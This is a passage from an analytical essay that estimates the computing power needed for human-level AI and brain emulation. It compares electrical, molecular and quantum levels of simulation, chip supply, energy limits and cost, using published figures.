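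Epoch AI says people can do many tasks that AI systems can't, "regardless of how much inference compute they use", meaning computing power for running the model. If so, dividing the total computing power of the world's chips by the amount one copy of a model needs doesn't give the number of human-equivalent workers, however little each copy needs. But Epoch AI also argues that millions of AI workers could learn from their experience and share what they learned, and so pick up missing skills very quickly. In that case they could all keep using the same parameters, and learning would add little to the computing power each one needs.

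Physical skill is also in dispute, and it matters for stricter definitions such as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's, which include manual work. A robot has to react within a fraction of a second, so it can't make up for a slow computer by taking longer to compute.

None of these gaps makes it likely that a system built like today's models would need 10^22 operations per second. To use that much at 50 tokens per second, a model would need 10^20 active parameters, about a billion times as many as Kimi K3. Someone who thinks human-level AI needs 10^22 operations per second therefore has to argue that the missing abilities require a completely different kind of machine, such as a detailed copy of the brain.

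## 10^22 operations per second: simulating every neuron in electrical detail

Copying a brain in detail is attractive because nobody would have to understand intelligence first. A laboratory would scan the brain, record how its cells connect, and program a computer with the rules for how each small part changes over time. If the scan and the rules were accurate enough, the computer would behave as the brain does, even if its builders didn't know why. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) worked out how much computing power this would take at different levels of detail. By their calculation, simulating the electrical activity of every neuron would take 10^22 operations per second.

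In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) count a model as an emulation only if it reproduces the causes of a brain's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. They contrast an emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The language model may imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

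### From connections to compartments

Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for the three coarsest levels they put numbers on are as follows.

| Level of detail | Parts to update | Operations per update | Updates per second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of about 1,000 neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 100 | 10^15 |
| Single neurons that send spikes | 10^15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 |
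| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^15 compartments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^22 |

The last level takes so much more because the voltage differs from one part of a neuron to another. A program can capture this by dividing the cell's branches into short pieces, or compartments, each with a voltage of its own. For every compartment it solves an equation of this form:

C × dV/dt = current through the membrane + current from neighbouring compartments + current from synapses

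V is the compartment's voltage, and C is its capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to change that voltage. The current through the membrane is laborious to compute because it flows through thousands of tiny channels that open and close as the voltage changes, and at every step the program has to calculate how many are open. The steps also have to be short, because a spike lasts only about a millisecond. With ten steps per millisecond, or 10,000 per second, the total is 10^15 × 1,000 × 10,000 = 10^22 operations per second.

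These factors are rough, and the published table contains two errors. The figures for spiking neurons multiply to 10^19, ten times the total that Sandberg and Bostrom give. In the row for electrical activity, they describe 1,000 operations as the number needed to simulate a millisecond but multiply as if each time step needed that many. If 1,000 operations cover a millisecond, the row comes to 10^21. They may have intended that total, since the Hodgkin–Huxley equations take about 1,200 operations to simulate one compartment for a millisecond.

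The number of compartments matters more. Dividing 10^15 compartments among 10^11 neurons gives each neuron 10,000, or about one per synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that a highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron, and that two to five may be enough in many situations. With 300 per neuron and everything else unchanged, the total falls to 3×10^20 operations per second.

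A simulated brain also needs a body and surroundings, but these take very little computing power by comparison. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate about 10^14 operations per second for a realistic body and several times that for surroundings that would convince all the senses. Together they would add less than a ten-millionth to the total.

The roadmap also forecasts that a billion dollars would buy 10^22 operations per second by about 2022 if supercomputers kept improving at the same rate, or by about 2049 if progress followed the slower trend in ordinary computers. At 2023 prices, a billion dollars' worth of H100 servers performs only about 2×10^19 operations per second. According to figures that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected, operations per dollar have grown more slowly than either trend.

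### A mouse cortex on a supercomputer

In their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic about what existing machines can do. They analysed two kinds of emulation. In the simpler one, each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. In the other, each neuron has five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley channels, and its synapses grow temporarily stronger or weaker with use. They conclude that even the second would fit on a cluster like xAI's Colossus, which was built with 100,000 H100s and can in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

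That is a hundredth of 10^22, mostly because it uses five compartments per neuron instead of 10,000. With so few compartments, the synapses take up most of the computation. If there are 10^15 synapses and the program updates each one every tenth of a millisecond, each operation in an update adds 10^19 operations per second. A program that updated synapses only when spikes arrived would need orders of magnitude fewer operations, though few existing simulators work this way on AI chips.

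Both versions leave out long-term changes in the synapses, so the emulated person couldn't form new memories and would fail almost any definition of human-equivalent. Both versions also omit glia and the slow chemical signals that alter whole circuits. Zanichelli and colleagues don't claim that their second version is an upper limit, and they call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much detail is necessary.

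A simulation presented in November 2025 gives some evidence of how much computing power more detailed models need in practice. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle, Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and their colleagues simulated a mouse's whole cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), their model has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. The model represents each neuron as a branching tree of compartments. The program took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, according to Liarokapis's *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

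Fugaku performs about 4×10^17 operations per second, so a machine 32 times as fast, at 1.3×10^19, could have run the mouse simulation in real time. That is close to the roadmap's figure. Sandberg and Bostrom put the mouse at 0.1% of the human number of synapses, which implies 10^19 operations per second for its whole brain. The table scales the Fugaku result up to a human brain in several ways.

| What is scaled up | Human amount | Ratio to the mouse model | Operations per second |
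|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, cortex only | 16 billion | 1,800 | 2×10^22 |
| Neurons, whole brain | 86 billion | 9,600 | 1×10^23 |
| Synapses, low count | 10^14 | 3,800 | 5×10^22 |
| Synapses, high count | 10^15 | 38,000 | 5×10^23 |

The row for all neurons is probably too high, because most human neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with few branches to simulate. All four rows use Fugaku's rated speed, which includes the time its processors spent waiting for data. If they did useful work a tenth of the time, the estimates would be ten times lower, ranging from 2×10^21 to 5×10^22. The 2008 figure of 10^22 has therefore held up well, considering that there was no simulation of this size to check it against.

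If Fugaku had enough memory to simulate a human brain at this level of detail, it would take between 34 hours and two weeks to run one second of brain activity.

None of this shows that the model does what a mouse's cortex does. In the Allen Institute's announcement, the simulated cortex is at rest, with no body and no task. Arkhipov says the result shows that "the door is open" to much larger models, while Yamazaki calls it only the first step. The simulation provides good evidence of how much computation the equations require, but very little about whether they are the right ones.

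### The brain's energy budget

Physics offers a different way to judge these numbers. At body temperature, the Landauer limit is about 3×10^-21 joules for each bit erased. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, which allows at most:

20 / (3×10^-21) ≈ 7×10^21 bit erasures per second

Ordinary arithmetic erases bits. Adding 2 and 3 gives 5, but you can't tell from the 5 whether the original numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. If every useful operation in the brain also erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than 7×10^21 operations per second. An emulation running at 10^22 would then do more arithmetic than the brain can, and some of it would simulate details that don't affect thought.

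Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is probably below this limit, mainly because the brain seems to operate far from it. If 10^14 spikes reach synapses every second, the brain has 2×10^-13 joules available for each, which is enough to erase about 70 million bits. Sending signals by pumping charged atoms in and out of cells takes far more energy than the minimum physics allows for handling information.

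The limit could fail in two ways, however. A computation that never discards information has no minimum energy requirement, and engineers have designed logic circuits on this principle, though nobody has found such a process in the brain. A more worrying possibility is that the brain uses physical processes that take little energy but many operations to simulate. A folding protein releases only enough energy to erase a few hundred bits at most, but simulating its atoms takes an enormous number of operations. The limit would be too low if thinking depended on many such events and no simpler description of them was enough.

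### A brain of 10^20 or 10^21

Some people think the brain really does compute at close to this rate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. Allyn-Feuer works on AI for the drug company GSK, and Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote his doctorate on possible successors to the transistor. They start from the usual 10^15 or 10^16 and multiply it by about 100,000, for two reasons:

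- A real neuron is about 1,000 times as complex as an artificial one. They base this on the large network that Beniaguev needed to predict one simulated cell. They add that a synapse contains hundreds of proteins, which it wouldn't need if it only had to store a single number.
- A neuron computes even when it stays silent, because it has to decide whether to fire. It could fire about 100 times per second but does so only about once. They compare counting only the spikes to "estimating file sizes by counting the 1s".

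The first reason has the same weaknesses as Beniaguev's experiment. The proteins don't add much support, since a synapse uses them to build, repair and supply itself as well as to compute.

The second reason is correct about silence but doesn't justify multiplying the whole total by 100. If each of the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons decides whether to fire 100 times per second, that makes 10^13 decisions per second. Even at 100 operations per decision, the total would be only 10^15 operations per second. The larger figure follows only if a computer must recheck all of a neuron's synapses for every decision, including synapses where nothing has happened.

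Energy is also a problem for the top of their range. If the brain performs 10^21 operations per second on 20 watts, each operation can use only 2×10^-20 joules. Cells power most of their work with a molecule called ATP, which releases about 8×10^-20 joules, so the brain would have to perform four operations per molecule. The spread of voltages along a neuron's branches could count as computation, and it doesn't use ATP directly. But the cell must then use ATP to restore the charges that have leaked, so it is hard to see how the computation could use so little energy.

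Self-driving cars are also hard to reconcile with such high figures. The computers that Nvidia sells for them perform around 10^15 operations per second. If the brain performs 10^20, a car has about a hundred-thousandth of a human driver's computing power. One of the two authors regularly rode in robotaxis in 2023 and thought they drove very well, though not yet as well as people. Perhaps driving uses very little of the brain, or engineers have found a far more efficient way to do it. In either case, an AI office worker might also need much less than 10^20.

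The authors accept that this could happen. They expect early AGI to be wasteful in some ways, since evolution had much longer to make brains efficient, but they point out that an AI in a call centre doesn't need a sense of smell or athletic reflexes. Because they can't decide between these considerations, they assign a 10% chance to each power of ten from 10^16 (or less) to 10^25 (or more), which gives a 40% chance that AGI needs at least 10^22.

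A spread this wide made more sense in 2023 than it does now. The language models of 2026 do much expert work at about 10^13 operations per second, a thousand times less than the lowest of the ten possibilities. This doesn't show how much computing power "nearly all valuable work" would take, but the remaining tasks seem less likely to need 10^25 than 10^16.

Their pessimism is more about cost than about whether anyone could build the machine. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, which they consider optimistic, a worker needing 10^21 operations per second would cost $2.5 million an hour, including about $100,000 for electricity. A hundred million such workers would use about 10^17 watts, which is comparable to all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They expect better hardware to cut the cost by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2043, but it would have to fall by a factor of at least 100,000 for AGI to be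 as cheap as people. If AGI does become that cheap by then, they are nearly certain it will be because it needs far less computation than the brain.

The same figures are much more encouraging for a single machine. A silicon wafer yields about 50 H100s, so the ten million chips needed for 10^22 operations per second would take 200,000 wafers. The world's most advanced factories made about 2 million wafers in 2022, so this is around five weeks' production, and only twice the number that the authors consider easy to make.

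### Are chips about to stop improving?

Dettmers also arrived at about 10^21 for the brain and concluded that computers would never catch up. In an argument quoted in the forum thread *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near*, he says that chips will soon reach physical limits, such as the speed of light and the difficulty of removing heat. He considers "two orders of magnitude of additional capability" realistic. A reader was astonished, because supercomputers already performed 10^18 operations per second and Dettmers seemed to be ruling out even a thousandfold improvement in the next century. Colossus has already reached 10^20, two orders of magnitude above 10^18, though in the less precise arithmetic that AI uses.

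Byrnes's pocket-calculator argument is the more basic objection. If a program could do the brain's thinking without simulating its parts, Dettmers could be right about the limits of chips and still wrong about AGI.

Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, makes a newer argument that doesn't depend on any estimate of the brain's computing power. He says arithmetic keeps getting cheaper as transistors shrink, but moving data to the arithmetic units improves much more slowly. Manufacturers could easily put 10^19 operations per second on one chip, but memory couldn't supply data fast enough to use that capacity. In his view, graphics chips reached their best performance for the money around 2018, and manufacturers have since relied on one-time improvements, such as faster memory and storing numbers in 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He considers those nearly used up, and expects improvements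 in how chips work together in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

He also argues that steady progress in general requires exponentially growing resources. For years, better chips supplied that growth at little extra cost. Without them, AI companies have to pay for it, and in December 2025 he predicted that further growth would become physically infeasible in one or two years.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected prices that partly support him. Between Nvidia's 2020 and 2023 servers, the number of transistors per dollar fell slightly, from 1.9 million to 1.8 million, but the number of 16-bit operations per second per dollar roughly doubled because the chips ran faster and did more with each transistor. This gain didn't come from switching to numbers with fewer bits, so it is hard to reconcile with a peak in 2018.

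Dan Fu, who leads a team at the cloud company Together AI that makes programs run faster on AI chips, replied a week after the essay appeared. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that developers leave most of their chips' computing power unused. Training typically uses about 20% of a chip's rated speed, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. He also thinks the models of the time didn't reflect what the newest chips could do, because developers had trained them on older chips. He expects software and chips designed for each other to bring another tenfold improvement.

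The two men debated the question in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers stressed how moving data limits performance and Fu stressed the performance that developers leave unused. Their views are closer than the titles of their essays suggest. Chips stand idle largely because they are waiting for data, as Dettmers argues, but clever programs can reduce the waiting, as Fu argues. Still, a chip can't exceed 100% of its rated speed, so going from 20% to the maximum would bring a one-time fivefold gain.

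Neither argument has much bearing on whether anyone can assemble 10^22 operations per second, because most of the recent growth has come from buying more chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that operations per dollar improve by about 27% a year over the long term, while the world's total AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in a recent year, so spending on chips must have roughly doubled. Dettmers is right that this can't go on for long, with spending already near $1 trillion a year. If spending levelled off and operations per dollar kept improving by 27% a year, it would take almost ten years before the same yearly budget bought ten times as much computing power.

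### The bill for ten million chips

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second and uses 700 watts. Reaching 10^22 would therefore take ten million H100s, which would use 7 gigawatts. Cooling and other electronics can raise this to between 14 and 20 gigawatts, roughly three or four times New York City's average consumption. Nvidia's newer B200 is more efficient, performing about 2.25×10^15 operations per second on 1,000 watts, so 4.4 million of them would be enough. They would use 4.4 gigawatts before cooling and other electronics.

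At 2023 prices, servers with ten million H100s would cost around $440 billion, compared with about $260 billion in 2020 dollars for the Apollo programme. Renting the chips at $2.50 an hour would cost $25 million for each hour of one emulated person's life, or about $220 billion a year. A simpler spiking model, at 10^18 operations per second, needs only 1,000 H100s for its computation, at $2,500 an hour. But Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that it also needs 8,000 terabytes of memory, which would fill 100,000 H100s and make it much more expensive.

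No single site comes close to 10^22 operations per second. Colossus, with its original 100,000 H100s, had a hundredth of that computing power. Companies planned to open several data centres of about one gigawatt in 2026. If each H100 and its share of the overheads uses 1.4 kilowatts, a one-gigawatt site could run about 700,000 of them and perform 7×10^20 operations per second. The simulation would need about fourteen such sites, or nine with B200s.

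The brain's long-distance signals are slow, which makes it easier to spread a simulation over many sites. A spike often takes ten milliseconds or more to travel between distant regions, while light travels about 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre in ten milliseconds. Engineers could simulate neighbouring neurons in the same building and use long cables only for connections that are already slow in the brain.

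In theory, the world has enough chips. Those sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and the project would have needed half of them. If the stock has grown between 2.6-fold and threefold again in 2026, it is now equivalent to 50 or 60 million H100s, and the project would need less than a fifth of it. At the end of 2024, before the stock tripled in 2025, all the world's AI chips together could perform only about 7×10^21 operations per second, which was not enough.

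Reaching 10^22 operations per second is therefore a large engineering project at the end of 2026, by the definition used here. A rich country or the biggest technology companies could pay for it over several years, and they already spend more than that on AI chips and data centres in a single year. They would have to want it very badly, though, because the same chips could run hundreds of millions of copies of a language model.

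The label is less certain for the emulation itself, because AI chips aren't well suited to the work. In Sandberg and Bostrom's model, the compartments have 10^16 changing quantities in total. At one byte each, each of the ten million chips would hold a gigabyte, which fits easily in its memory. But a chip would have to read and rewrite that gigabyte 10,000 times per second. That means moving 2×10^13 bytes per second, and an H100 can move only about 3.4×10^12, so the emulation would run about six times slower than a living brain. With the four bytes per quantity that Zanichelli and colleagues assume, it would run about 24 times slower.

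H100s also reach 10^15 operations per second only when they multiply large tables of 16-bit numbers, as language models do. On ordinary 32-bit calculations, they reach about a fifteenth of that speed. Simulating a brain in real time could therefore take 60 million to 240 million H100s, or roughly one to four times the present stock.

Zanichelli and colleagues consider this mismatch the main hardware problem for emulating mammals, and it has been getting worse. Every two years, over two decades, the computing power of chips has tripled, while the speed of memory has grown 1.6-fold and that of the links between chips 1.4-fold. A project with hundreds of billions of dollars would presumably design its own chips, with more memory close to the arithmetic units. It could also accept a slower emulation. A mind running on ten million H100s at a twentieth of human speed would still be a working copy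 of a person, though too slow to meet the definition of human-equivalent.

The project would also need a detailed scan of a brain, which is currently further away than the computer. Biologists took nearly 40 years to get from the wiring diagram of *C. elegans* to one of a fruit fly, which has 140,000 neurons. Software traces the neurons through millions of microscope images, and people have to correct its mistakes. For a single mouse brain, the corrections alone could cost $1 billion at recent prices, although a new AI system reportedly makes this work 84 times faster.

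A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what the equations require, such as how many channels of each kind a stretch of membrane contains. Researchers would have to infer these numbers from cell shapes or measure them in living tissue. No method can yet record every spike in any animal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

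## 10^28 operations per second: simulating the brain's molecules

An electrical simulation treats a neuron as a set of leaky tubes. A real neuron contains around a billion protein molecules of some 10,000 kinds, which form its channels, adjust its synapses and control its genes. If thinking depends on the detailed behavior of these molecules, a working simulation of the brain has to include them, and 10^22 operations per second is not enough.

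### From concentrations to single molecules

Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated the computing power needed to simulate the brain's chemistry. They assumed that each update takes 1,000 operations at every level in the table.

| What the simulation tracks | Quantities | Updates per second | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | 10^19 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
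| States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| Where in the cell the complexes are | 10^21 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| Every single molecule | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

The estimates in the first four rows are based on dividing the brain into 10^16 compartments, ten times as many as for the electrical simulation. Each compartment needs 100 numbers for its small molecules, or 1,000 with proteins included. Proteins join into complexes that can be in several states, which adds another factor of ten. Up to this point, the computing requirement rises only because there is more to track. Tracking positions within the cell also requires time steps a hundred times shorter, because positions change faster than concentrations. For single molecules, the steps shrink to a millionth of a billionth of a second, which accounts for nine of the thirteen orders of magnitude between the last two rows.

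A budget of 10^28 operations per second falls between the third and fourth rows. At that level, arithmetic is a bigger problem than memory. About 1.3 billion H100s could hold the states of all protein complexes, which would take up 10^8 terabytes, but the arithmetic for the same simulation would need a trillion H100s.

The figures for concentrations are probably too high, because much of this chemistry is slow. Carlsmith cites biologists who say chemical computation in synapses takes seconds, and others who call the reading of a gene "rapid" when it happens within minutes. If a program updated protein concentrations once per second instead of 10,000 times, the 10^26 in the table would fall to 10^22, the same as for the electrical simulation. Some reactions, such as those involving calcium, are too fast for one update per second, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

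### How much detail is enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford, where they informally polled participants on how much detail an emulation needs. Most chose a level between spiking neurons and concentrations of small molecules, which would take 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second. Two thought simpler models might be enough. Two others thought the first emulations might have to include the states or positions of protein complexes, which would take around 10^28 operations per second, because researchers wouldn't yet know what they could leave out. They thought later emulations could mostly run on much simpler models once researchers understood the basics.

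How much detail a brain simulation can leave out depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. In a laser, countless atoms interact with light, but a program can predict the beam accurately from a few large-scale quantities without following the atoms. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies keep changing the large ones, so a program can't ignore them. If the brain is like the laser at some level of detail, a simulation at that level is enough, but if it is like the fluid at every level, no practical computer could emulate it.

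There is some evidence that small causes can affect behaviour, since stimulating a single neuron can change what an animal does in a perception task. But a neuron is far larger than a molecule, and an emulation doesn't have to reproduce every random event in the brain. The brain is noisy, and a person whose neurons had fired slightly differently this morning would still be the same person. A program can therefore often replace the random behaviour of molecules with a random number. For example, it can draw one number with the right odds to determine whether a synapse releases its chemical when a spike arrives, without simulating the proteins involved.

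Researchers could test this without a computer that performs 10^28 operations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest running the most detailed model possible and simplifying it until its behaviour changes. A machine that performs 10^22 operations per second could simulate a millionth of the brain at the molecular level in real time. That is about 86,000 neurons, enough to study a small circuit.

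### Thagard's argument for molecules

In *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002), the philosopher Paul Thagard argues that chemistry matters to thought. He begins with the single cell. Molecules bind to receptors on its surface, set off chains of reactions inside it and cause it to release other molecules, so the cell has inputs, internal processing and outputs. Attaching a phosphate group to a protein can switch it on or off, and an enzyme can amplify a signal by activating hundreds of other molecules. These reactions are computation in the strict sense, since Marcelo Magnasco proved in 1997 that chemical reactions can carry out any computation a general-purpose computer can.

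Thagard then argues that chemistry changes how a network of neurons works. In the usual models, only the neurons connected to a cell affect whether it fires. In a real brain, nitric oxide drifts to neighbouring cells without passing through a synapse, and a neuron can trigger the release of a hormone that travels through the body and returns to affect distant neurons. These effects last from milliseconds to days.

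Finally, he connects this to intelligence through emotion. Brain chemicals affect mood, and mood affects how people solve problems and make decisions. Patients with damage to the links between the cortex and the amygdala, a region important for emotion, can still do arithmetic and speak well, but they make very poor decisions.

Thagard counts 10^17 proteins in the brain's neurons, supposes that each neuron can influence a million others through hormones, and multiplies the two to get 10^23 calculations per second. (The 10^21 given for him above was therefore too low.) But his protein count contains a multiplication error, since a billion proteins per neuron times 100 billion neurons is 10^20, not 10^17. Correcting it raises the total to 10^26, the same as Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for tracking protein concentrations.

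The agreement means little, because Thagard multiplies a number of parts by a number of connections, neither of which is a rate, and calls the result calculations per second. This assumes that every protein sends one signal per second along every connection, but hormones are far slower than that. The same method would also make the liver as powerful a computer as the brain, since a liver has at least as many cells as the brain has neurons, and a typical cell has about a billion proteins.

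Thagard's examples are better evidence that a brain simulation needs to include chemistry than that it needs molecular detail. Caffeine improves problem solving by blocking a chemical called adenosine, but it reaches the whole brain at once, so a simulation could represent its effect with a concentration for each region and a rule for how that concentration changes the neurons there. This adds very little to the computation needed to simulate the neurons. Molecular detail would be needed if the exact position or state of individual proteins carried information that a few such numbers couldn't capture, but Thagard gives no example of that.

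He compares models of the mind to maps, which need different amounts of detail for different purposes, and he doesn't claim that every model has to include molecules. He expects engineers to build very intelligent machines in other ways, as IBM did for chess, but he doubts that such machines would have all of a person's mental capacities, especially consciousness. He therefore presents 10^23 as an estimate for the brain, not as a requirement for useful AI.

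### Switches in the cell's skeleton

Sandberg and Bostrom list an estimate of 10^28 operations per second from Jack Tuszynski's 2006 work on microtubules, which are made of the protein tubulin. The estimate treats each unit of tubulin as a switch that holds one bit and can flip within nanoseconds. With 8×10^19 bits in the brain, the estimate implies that each bit flips about once every eight nanoseconds.

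The anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff has made the idea better known. In *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe*, he multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10^7 tubulins per neuron and 10^9 flips per second to get 10^27 operations per second, compared with 10^18 for synapses. In the podcast interview *Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*, he uses 10^8 tubulins per neuron and 10^7 flips per second, which gives 10^26. He also argues there that AI researchers who count only the firing of neurons have set their target too low. The New Atlantis (2009) reported a figure of 10^25 from his talk at that year's Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI.

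These estimates of what the switches might do differ by a factor of 1,000 because nobody has measured how many tubulins switch, or how fast, in a way that affects thought. An interviewer for the Brain Preservation Foundation pointed out that, in standard neuroscience, microtubules have other jobs, such as holding the cell in shape, carrying material around inside it and helping it divide. Microtubules also do these jobs in liver cells. Carlsmith left them out of his estimate partly because he had the impression that they don't feature prominently in the field.

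### Ten trillion chips

If simulating one brain needed 10^28 operations per second, it would take ten trillion H100s, each performing 10^15 operations per second and drawing 700 watts. Together they would draw 7,000 terawatts, which is 350 times the rate of about 20 terawatts at which humanity uses energy of all kinds.

The simulation would still be impractical with newer chips. It would need 4.4 trillion of Nvidia's B200s, which would draw 4,400 terawatts, or 220 times what humanity uses, not counting cooling. If this power came from fuel or nuclear reactors, the waste heat would average almost 9 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, more than twice the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Nvidia's Rubin chip, due in the second half of 2026, can perform up to 5×10^16 operations per second on 4-bit numbers, but the simulation would still need 200 billion of them.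 A 4-bit number also has only 16 possible values, too few to track small changes in a concentration.

Making ten trillion H100s would take 200 billion silicon wafers, at 50 chips per wafer. The most advanced factories in 2022 would have needed 100,000 years to produce that many. At 2023 server prices, the chips would cost about $440 quadrillion, nearly 4,000 times the world's annual economic output.

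If the total computing power of the world's AI chips kept tripling every year, it would reach 10^28 operations per second in about twelve years, which mainly shows that growth can't stay that fast for long.

### How much better can chips get?

A more efficient chip would reduce the power needed, but conventional chips have a limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, tried to estimate it for CMOS, the technology in practically all present processors. A CMOS chip uses energy mainly to switch its transistors and to charge the wires between them. For both, they worked out the lowest plausible cost:

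- Switching a transistor reliably takes at least 3×10^-20 to 10^-18 joules, which is roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit.
- One multiplication of 4-bit numbers takes between 30 and 3,000 switches.
- Each switch also charges at least one wire. The energy for this depends on the wire's length and on the square of the voltage, which they think could fall from about 0.7 volts to somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6.

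They combined these ranges by repeatedly drawing random values from them. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7×10^15 operations per joule for 4-bit numbers. They expect the energy per operation to grow with the square of the number of bits, so the limit for 16-bit numbers is 2.9×10^14 operations per joule. That is about 200 times the efficiency of an H100 and about 130 times that of the newer B200. Efficiency has recently doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate chips would reach the limit about 21 years after the H100.

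At the limit, 10^28 operations per second would take 34 terawatts, which is still more than humanity's total energy use and about ten times the electricity the world generates. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five either way, so the true figure could easily be 7 terawatts or 170. By the definition used here, the simulation is still impossible with foreseeable technology, though by a smaller margin than with an H100. A civilisation with several times our energy supply might be able to run one.

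Sandberg and Bostrom extended past trends without such a limit, so their forecasts look very different. They projected that a million dollars would buy 10^27 operations per second by 2052 if supercomputers kept improving at the same pace, or by 2100 on the slower trend for ordinary computers. Even at the limit that Ho and colleagues calculated, a conventional machine of that speed would draw more than three terawatts, nearly as much as all the world's power stations produce. No million-dollar computer could draw that much power, so either the trend has to end or another technology has to replace conventional machines.

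### What physics allows

The laws of physics are much more generous than CMOS. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers to get a 16-bit result normally erases at least 16 bits. At the Landauer limit of 3×10^-21 joules per bit:

10^28 × 16 × 3×10^-21 ≈ 5×10^8 watts

That is half a gigawatt, or about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. The intermediate steps also erase bits. Carlsmith cites a 2011 study by Ismo Hänninen and colleagues in which the most efficient standard multiplier design erases 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers. For 16-bit numbers that is 2,048 bits, which raises the power to about 60 gigawatts, still hundreds of times less than the 34 terawatts for ideal CMOS.

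Physics allows speeds far above 10^28 operations per second. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most 5×10^50 operations per second, although its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. The obstacle to reaching 10^28 is that nobody knows how to build a computer that comes close to that limit.

### Simulating chemistry and doing its work

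The same limit is the main argument that the brain itself does not perform 10^28 operations per second. If each operation erased just one bit, the brain would need 30 megawatts, 1.5 million times the 20 watts it runs on.

Most of the operations in a molecular simulation of the brain calculate movements that molecules make on their own. In warm water, molecules jostle, collide and spread out without using any of the brain's energy, but a computer has to use energy to calculate each movement. A litre of water contains about 3×10^25 molecules. At Sandberg and Bostrom's rates for single molecules, simulating it would take 3×10^43 operations per second, three times their figure for the human brain. The number of operations needed to simulate something's molecules therefore doesn't show how intelligent it is.

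A simulation of the brain might have to include the movements of its molecules if no simpler description, using a few numbers in place of the chemistry, gave the right result.

An experiment shows that an important effect of complicated chemistry can be reproduced with relatively little extra computation, even in learning, where molecular detail seems most likely to matter. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed in 2016 that a synapse behaves like several linked quantities, some changing quickly and others slowly. This would help explain how the brain can learn new things without wiping out old ones. Carlsmith reports that when another group gave each synapse in an artificial network 30 extra quantities of this kind, the program took only one and a half to two times as long to run, and the network became less likely to forget old skills while learning new ones. A real synapse may do more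 than this.

Human-level AI needs 10^28 operations per second only if no such shortcut works for the brain and no other kind of machine can do the same intellectual work. The second condition is very hard to defend, because the language models of 2026 already do much of that work at about 10^13 operations per second. For a faithful copy of a particular person, the first condition alone would be enough to require 10^28.

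### Reversible and quantum loopholes

The 30-megawatt argument depends on the assumption that operations erase information, and they don't have to. If a computer multiplies A by B and keeps A as well as the answer, it can recover B by division (unless A is zero), so it has erased nothing. In principle, any computation can work this way, with a manageable amount of extra time and memory. A brain that used reversible operations could perform more of them than its energy use seems to allow.

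The hardware for this would have to be extraordinarily refined. Michael Frank, who researches reversible computing, expects that future engineers with such machines would see today's best chips as we see stone tablets. The brain seems a poor candidate for such hardware because it is warm and noisy and relies on the diffusion of chemicals, which can't be undone without spending energy. A typical spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the Landauer minimum energy for erasing one bit.

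Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted did not rule out reversible computation in the brain. Frank thinks that some brain processes could be close to reversible, and Paul Christiano pointed out that evolution might have relied on reversible operations from the start if suitable mechanisms existed. But Christiano was also very confident that the brain uses at least ten molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, to do the equivalent of one floating-point operation. The brain can use at most about 2×10^20 of these molecules per second, so by that reckoning 2×10^19 operations per second would be more than enough to match it, and 10^28 is 500 million times that figure.

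Quantum processes would be a bigger loophole. Hameroff and the physicist Roger Penrose propose that microtubules perform quantum computations that produce consciousness. Most scientists have long dismissed the theory. According to Discover's *Can Quantum Physics Explain Consciousness?*, newer findings make some of Hameroff's claims more plausible than people had supposed but don't confirm the theory. Hartmut Neven of Google took an interest in it because understanding how the brain runs on so little energy could save the company a lot of money.

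If the theory were right, an ordinary computer might need far more than 10^28 operations per second. A full description of a quantum system can double in size with every two-state part added, so 93 tubulins in a shared quantum state could take 10^28 numbers to describe, and a neuron contains millions of tubulins. A quantum computer would then be the sensible machine for the job, and a count of floating-point operations would be of very little use in working out how large it had to be.

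## The cost of creating the system, as opposed to running it

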